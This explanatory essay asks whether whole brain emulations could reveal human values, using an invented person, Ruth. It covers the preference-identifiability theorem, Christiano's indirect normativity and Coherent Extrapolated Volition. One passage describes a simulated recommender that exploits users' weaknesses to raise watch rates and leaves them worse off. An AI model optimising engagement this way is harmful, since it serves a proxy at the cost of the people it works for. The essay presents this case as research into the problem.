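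Researchers using an emulation would find it hardest to study what a person would value after years of reflection. At eight times human speed, emulating a year of Ruth's thought would take about six and a half weeks and cost $82 million. Nobody could check the result against the original Ruth, and if the emulation is built after the first general AI, it may come too late to influence the most important decisions.

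### When the copy's chemistry is slightly wrong

Small chemical differences can change the traits researchers would want to study. SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, alter how people process emotions, and sleep deprivation interferes with storing memories. Researchers have linked a single amino acid difference in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, to differences in how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might talk sensibly and remember its past, yet behave as the original person would after months on a drug.

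Comparing copies of the same emulation doesn't remove this problem. Suppose the chance that Ruth donates is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)),

where u is how strongly she leans towards donating. She donates 70% of the time with the first wording and 45% with the second, so the change in wording lowers u by about 1.05. Now suppose an error in the copy's chemistry makes it more generous and adds 2 to u. It would donate 95% of the time with the first wording and 86% with the second. The wording has exactly the same effect on u, but researchers would see a drop of 9 points instead of 25 and conclude that Ruth's generosity was much more stable than it is.

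They could guard against this by recording a few hundred of Ruth's choices before the scan and checking that the emulation makes similar ones. That would catch a large error in how generous the emulation generally is. It would be much less useful for catching errors in rare decisions, or in how what she wants changes over several years.

### Experiments on someone who may be conscious

The more faithful the copy, the more useful it is as evidence about human values, and the stronger the reason to think it is conscious. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, explore this with Emma, a fictional emulation that a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her processing is so disordered that she can hardly have beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, her states resemble dreaming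 or psychosis, and after about another million she becomes coherent. The company then tests her in a secure virtual environment.

Bradley and Saad argue that making such a being safe could easily involve deceiving it, causing it to suffer, altering its goals and destroying it. They think it deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems until people have resolved these problems, though they don't claim that doing so ethically is impossible.

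The donation experiment raises most of the same concerns on a small scale. Its 600 ten-minute runs add up to 100 hours of possible experience. The researchers lower Ruth's mood in some runs and tell her things that may be false in others. Deleting each copy afterwards may end 600 lives, or it may only make Ruth forget ten minutes 600 times. Which description is right depends on unsettled questions about personal identity.

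Ruth could consent before the scan, but research participants can normally change their minds. If a copy asked to stop, the researchers could restart it from before the request. Even if the copy had only a 10% chance of agreeing each time, 22 attempts would give them a 90% chance of at least one yes. To make her consent meaningful, they would have to treat the first refusal as binding on every later copy started from the same state.

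## Why a complete description may not settle what a person values

Even if researchers had a perfect emulation of Ruth, the woman in the invented donation experiment, and could work out what she would do in any situation, they might not know what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a complete description of someone's behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, unless the observer assumes something about how well the person pursues them.

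They describe a person using two mathematical objects. The reward function, R, scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy, π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation:

p(R) = π

A situation can include everything that has happened to the person so far, so the policy also covers how they learn and change. The observer knows π and wants to find R, but doesn't know p.

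### Three explanations for a cup of tea

Ruth chooses tea over cake in a café. She may want tea, she may want cake and choose badly, or she may order tea out of habit.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for cake | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants tea | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| She wants cake and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| She acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the rewards |

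Watching Ruth for longer doesn't settle what she values, because an observer can extend each explanation to cover new behaviour. Suppose she chooses tea when she is rested and cake when she is tired. An observer could say that her wants change with her energy and she always satisfies them, that she always picks what she doesn't want, or that she has two habits. Most people would say instead that she wants to eat less sugar and her willpower fails when she is tired, which also fits her choices.

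Ruth's answers to questions are also behaviour. If she says she regrets eating the cake, she may mean it, or she may love cake and be embarrassed to admit it.

Any reward function fits a person's behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores the rewards and always returns π, the policy the person follows.

How someone tries to help Ruth depends on which explanation they accept. A helper who thinks tired Ruth wants cake will bring her some, while one who thinks her willpower is failing will put it away. If the helper serves tea and her true rewards are −1 for tea and 1 for cake, she loses 2, the largest possible loss. Choosing by coin toss would reduce the worst-case average loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that someone who knows nothing about the reward function cannot guarantee a loss smaller than half the maximum.

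### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often have several explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They show that three absurd explanations of a whole life are about as simple as any explanation can be:

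- (p_π, 0): the person wants nothing, and the planner p_π produces the behaviour regardless.
- (p_g, R_π): the reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the greedy planner p_g picks the highest immediate reward.
- (−p_g, −R_π): the person wants to avoid everything they do, and the planner always picks the lowest reward.

These extend the habit, wanting-tea and choosing-badly explanations to everything the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate because either the planner or the reward function contains all the information about the person, and the other is almost empty.

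The degenerate pairs are simple because each can be built from the shortest explanation that fits. A program for that explanation needs only a short addition to produce π, by applying the planner to the reward function, and another short addition to turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. If the shortest explanation takes a billion bits and the two additions together take 1,000, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,001,000 bits.

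A reversed explanation is more troubling. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Ruth's behavior might be explained by her loving her friends and usually acting on that love, but another explanation of similar complexity is that she hates them and usually acts against her own wishes.

Two explanations of similar length can still differ enough to matter. A common way to apply Occam's razor halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so an explanation that is ten bits shorter is about 1,000 times as likely. But the proof doesn't show which of the two is shorter, and that could depend on the programming language.

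Not every step in the argument is a theorem.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner | Proved |
| The three degenerate pairs are among the simplest explanations | Proved for languages in which the additions are short |
| The reversed pair is about as complex as the original | Proved under the same condition |
| The explanation that people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjecture, argued informally |

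The condition on languages is necessary because someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is written as a single digit. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary programming languages can express a minus sign or a search for the largest number very briefly.

To support the conjecture, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable explanation would have to specify every bias precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation would have to include the size of each effect. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule that separates wants from mistakes, but they have not found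 one that everyone accepts.

This is the weakest part of the case, because Ruth's policy already includes what she would say about her own mistakes. A short rule might therefore be enough, such as "count as a mistake whatever Ruth would call one if asked after a good night's sleep". Armstrong and Mindermann reply that her answers would depend on details such as the order of the questions. But a rule could specify the order and still be short. We would still have to explain why that rule is the right one, and we couldn't do so by appealing to its simplicity.

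### Better predictions don't identify mistakes

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks how to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it far from solved.

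A faithful emulation would provide something close to this table, since researchers could run it to find any entry. But a perfect prediction of Ruth's behaviour includes her mistakes. To choose better than she does, an AI would need to know which parts of her behaviour to keep, and it wouldn't learn that from more accurate predictions.

Christiano thinks simple assumptions about human error work well enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another. They probably fail for tasks such as designing a city, where people disagree about the aim and make systematic mistakes. Asking what the brain is optimising doesn't help, because the most principled answer may be reproductive success, which most people don't want above all else.

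Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a video recommender to show what happens when a system caters to people's weaknesses as well as their preferences. Each day it chose one of 1,000 videos for a simulated user, whose chance of watching to the end depended on five real preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. One version was given all ten and aimed to get the video watched. Another chose the video that best matched the preferences.

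| Aim of the recommender | Videos watched to the end | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Get the video watched | 77% | −2.4 |
| Match the user's preferences | 46% | About +3 |

A value of zero means the user would have done equally well doing something else. The researchers could calculate these values only because they had decided in advance which five features were preferences, and nobody has such a list for Ruth.

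### What an emulation adds

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes complete knowledge of behaviour, but an emulation would also reveal its internal causes. They give an example in which knowing these causes helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one of the 990 pairs of cards he could hold would beat her hand, but he is betting confidently. Alice decides to call.

Alice may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. We could tell these opposite motives for the same action apart by examining her internal program, which uses the cards in the first case and Bob's behaviour in the second.

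A complete description of a brain emulation can reveal what the person values only if the observer knows what its parts represent. A variable in a computer program may be called "cards", but neurons have no labels, so researchers would have to work out what a group of neurons represents by changing the emulation's visual input and recording how the group responds.

An emulation could rule out some explanations of why Ruth orders tea. Researchers could let her drink tea until she no longer enjoys it, then offer the choice again. If she still orders tea, habit becomes a more likely explanation. They could also look for a circuit that works out the value of each option and then picks the lowest, as the choosing-badly explanation requires, but they would be very unlikely to find one.

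The reversed explanation, that Ruth seeks out what she dislikes, also looks much weaker once researchers can see the brain. If her reward signals make her approach things, enjoy them and learn to seek them again, then calling them "aversion signals" and saying she dislikes those things is just an odd use of the word "dislike".

Self-control is a harder case. Suppose the reward signal in Ruth's brain is 8 for cake and 5 for tea, in arbitrary units. A control circuit in the prefrontal cortex then lowers the value of cake by 4, and she chooses tea.

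| Which signal counts as what she wants | Cake | Tea | Choosing tea is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal before the control circuit acts | 8 | 5 | An error that costs her 3 |
| The signal after the control circuit acts | 4 | 5 | Self-control that gains her 1 |

Both accounts describe the same neurons and predict that silencing the control circuit would make her choose cake, so running that experiment wouldn't show which account is right.

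More facts about Ruth could make one account more convincing. Suppose the circuit is active because a doctor warned her about her blood sugar, but the doctor had read the wrong file. If she takes the cake once she learns this, most people would call her earlier refusal a mistake. They would be assuming that choices based on true beliefs are better evidence of what someone wants than choices based on false ones.

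Another common assumption is that a person's real wants are the ones they endorse. If Ruth is glad the next day that she refused the cake, that suggests self-control. But someone with an eating disorder may also be glad to have refused food, and many people would see that as part of the illness. Anyone who treats the two cases differently needs a further assumption about when to trust a person's endorsement.

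Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong argue that they are needed because a reward function and planner together contain more information than the behaviour they produce. If an observer considers the three explanations of Ruth's tea equally likely, identifying the right one takes another log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. Observing more of her behaviour can't supply those bits if all three explanations predict the same behaviour.

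Internal data can supply some of the missing information, and nobody has proved an equivalent theorem for an observer who can see every neuron. But a model can predict the activity of every neuron without labelling any of it "want" or "mistake". The labels have to come from an account of what those words mean, and people can defend such an account with good reasons but can't read it directly from a brain.

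### Preferences inside mental models

Armstrong later proposed one such account in a research agenda, *Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function*. According to the Future of Life Institute (2019), the agenda leaves most of the work of inferring preferences to an AI, but people must build in the right assumptions.

Armstrong's main assumption is that preferences exist in people's mental models. When someone imagines being rich and being poor, and prefers being rich, that comparison is a partial preference. It covers one difference between two imagined situations and leaves everything else the same. Researchers would identify many such comparisons, measure their strength, and combine them into a single scale.

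People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wishing they were more generous. In the proposal, these preferences can raise or lower the weight of the ones they are about. If Ruth imagines the cake and wants it, but also wishes she cared less about sweets, that wish lowers the weight of her desire for the cake.

An emulation would suit this method. Most of Ruth's partial preferences don't exist until something makes her imagine the situation they concern, and restarting the emulation before each question would stop one answer from influencing the next.

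Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as preferences is a choice that the facts don't require. The choice is sensible for Ruth's view of cake, which she can easily imagine, but less convincing for things people value without ever picturing an alternative, such as being able to trust their own memories.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of what human values mean, and that measuring values on a single scale ignores the possibility that some can't be compared. If Ruth thinks of loyalty as something she owes her friends, a number for how much she prefers loyal acts may predict her behaviour but leave out her reason for it.

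### Describing values and justifying them

Even a complete and correct account of what Ruth values would not show that those values are good. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. If Ruth enjoys humiliating her rival, it doesn't follow that she ought to. That conclusion needs another premise, such as "people ought to do what they enjoy", which many people would reject.

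Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's is-ought gap. The comparison is useful, but it can blur two separate questions. One is whether Ruth wants tea, which is a psychological question, although answering it may require assumptions about what wanting is. The other is whether anyone should help her get what she wants, which is a moral question that would remain even if everyone agreed on what she wants.

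The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that science can nevertheless help people decide which moral judgements to trust. In a 2008 essay, *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, he discussed why people approve of diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but not of pushing someone in front of it. Brain scans had linked dilemmas involving direct personal harm to greater activity in brain areas associated with emotion. Greene suggested that people evolved an emotional aversion to violence at close range long before anyone could kill from a distance by pulling a switch.

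He concluded that intuitions against pushing deserve less trust, because they respond to something that doesn't matter morally, such as how close the victim is. That would weaken the case for moral theories that rely on those intuitions and favour theories that judge actions by their consequences.

The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009, in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*. He reconstructed the best version of Greene's argument roughly as follows:

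1. Intuitions against pushing respond to how personal the harm is.
2. How personal the harm is doesn't matter morally.
3. Therefore these intuitions are poor evidence about what is right.

The second premise is a moral claim, and no brain scan supports it. Berker argued that the conclusion rests essentially on this premise, and that a philosopher could reach the same conclusion just by comparing cases. He also pointed out that an evolutionary origin can't count against the intuitions on only one side, because evolution presumably also shaped the intuition that five deaths are worse than one.

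He questioned the first premise too, with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Someone can save them by pushing it, but the turntable will crush a bystander. The harm seems as direct as in the original case, yet many people find pushing acceptable.

Berker is right that the argument needs a moral premise. But a premise that almost everyone accepts can lead to a surprising conclusion when combined with a new fact. Suppose 20 of 100 copies of Ruth approve of killing one person to save five when they would have to touch the victim, and 60 approve when they could use a pole. If Ruth believes that touch makes no moral difference, she has learned that her judgements are less reliable than she thought. An emulation could reveal many such conflicts, but Ruth would still have to decide whether to change her judgement or accept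 that touch matters.

### Letting an emulated person decide

An alternative is to let the emulated Ruth reflect on her wants and mistakes, separate them herself, and report her conclusions.

Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) turns this idea into a precise goal for an AI. It starts with a mathematical description of one person's brain. The emulated person can then use an imaginary computer with unlimited power to think for as long as they like, run simulations or create other people to work with. His short summary, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, describes the AI as adopting whatever values the person eventually decides on.

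The AI could reason about how this process would probably end without running it, just as people can be fairly sure that Ruth wouldn't come to approve of torture after a century of thought. This would avoid running an emulation of Ruth for 100 years, which would take 12.5 years and cost $8.2 billion at the speed and cost calculated earlier.

A commenter on the summary doubted that an AI could make such predictions from the formal definition alone. To a system that can't yet model people, a brain scan might be as uninformative as an encrypted file. Christiano replied that the AI could learn by watching people or asking them. He didn't consider the proposal an adequate way to control AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

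*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive. It would act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had developed together. Yudkowsky illustrates the basic idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is to have box B.

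A problem like the one with the tea arises when Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he actually hates Steve but sincerely wants to stop acting out of hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because Fred's own wish to be a better person determines which of his motives count.

In *Extrapolating Values Without Outsourcing*, Mitchell Porter objected to handing this problem to emulated people. He thought researchers should study how people make decisions, improve that decision-making process by its own standards, and then build the result into an AI. He also expected AIs unlike human minds to arrive before whole brain emulation.

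The second step of Porter's plan runs into the labelling problem. To improve Ruth's decisions by her own standards, researchers need to know which parts of her brain set those standards and which only produce mistakes. Letting her deliberate avoids this problem, but it assumes that her conclusions should override what she wants now.

### Where the deliberation starts

The outcome may depend on who deliberates, what they know at the start and what mood they are in. Suppose x measures how much someone favours strict moral rules over good consequences, from −1 to 1, and each round of reflection strengthens whichever way they already lean:

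new x = 1.5x − 0.5x³

After eight rounds, someone who starts at 0.1 reaches 0.998, and someone who starts at −0.1 reaches −0.998. A small initial difference, perhaps caused by a book read just beforehand, would become an almost complete disagreement. Another person's reflection might instead weaken extreme views, so that any starting view ended up near the middle.

Christiano's proposal is vulnerable to this because it starts with one person in a very strange environment. Commenters worried that the person's early choices about the environment could affect everything after, or that the person would use the unlimited computer for pleasure and never finish. Christiano expected the person to create a pleasant place to work and perhaps a community. He conceded that people who realised they existed only in a hypothetical might change their views about the moral importance of hypothetical people.

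Yudkowsky includes everybody, which reduces the influence of any one person's mood. But somebody still has to define what "knew more" and "thought faster" mean. He concedes that different definitions might lead to different outcomes, each good by its own standards. He would accept any outcome that was a good place to live, but judging whether it was good requires a standard from outside the process.

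Researchers with an emulation could at least measure how much a person's conclusions depend on their starting state, by running 20 deliberations from different saved states and comparing the results. If all 20 agreed, the share of similar starting states that lead to a different conclusion would probably be below 14%. Agreement would show that the conclusion was stable, but all 20 copies could overlook the same thing.

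### When people disagree

Christiano's proposal has no built-in way to settle disagreements between people. The emulated person might conclude that everyone's wishes count equally, or might favour their own family or religion. One commenter suggested that the emulated people might turn out to be selfish on reflection and direct the AI to serve them instead of people outside the emulation.

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, gives the example that nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips. Preventing something would require less agreement than causing a specific outcome. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

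Strength of feeling would also matter. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. In a population of 100, if the minority's preference has a strength of 8 and the majority's has a strength of 1, the weighted totals are 80 and 60, so the minority's preference wins.

But this calculation needs a common scale for how strongly people want things. Doubling every number in Ruth's reward function leaves her best choices unchanged, so we can't tell from her choices whether she wants something twice as much as Fred does. Researchers could use emulations to compare the activity in their brains, but someone would still have to decide that equal activity means equal wanting. If the minority's true strength were 5, the totals would be 50 against 60, and the majority would win.

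### Drift over long deliberation

A person who thinks for centuries may end up with values that their earlier self would reject. Part of the change could be due to chance. Suppose one of Ruth's values has a score out of 100, and random events shift it by about 2 points a year. If the shifts are independent, the typical total change grows with the square root of time, so it reaches 20 points after 100 years. Two copies that were identical at the start would typically differ by about 28 points by then.

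Isolation could make things worse. One commenter on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* imagined spending a lifetime in a box answering a moral question, becoming resentful, and giving the wrong answer out of spite. Working with a community might prevent this, but another commenter pointed out that the first person would have to create the community and keep everyone's values stable, including their own.

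Yudkowsky would give less weight to conclusions that are harder to explain to people today, especially if they call for some specific action. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. The judge could prevent a disaster but could also block moral progress. Many Americans in 1800 would have rejected the America of 2000, some of them because it had abolished slavery.

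Ruth's original self could act as a judge of this kind. Researchers could keep her saved state from the first day, restart it after the long deliberation, and have the later Ruth explain her conclusions to it. If the original Ruth agreed, the later Ruth might have found good reasons or just become very persuasive. If the original Ruth disagreed, she might have caught a corrupted value, or she might need another 50 years of thought to understand the conclusions.
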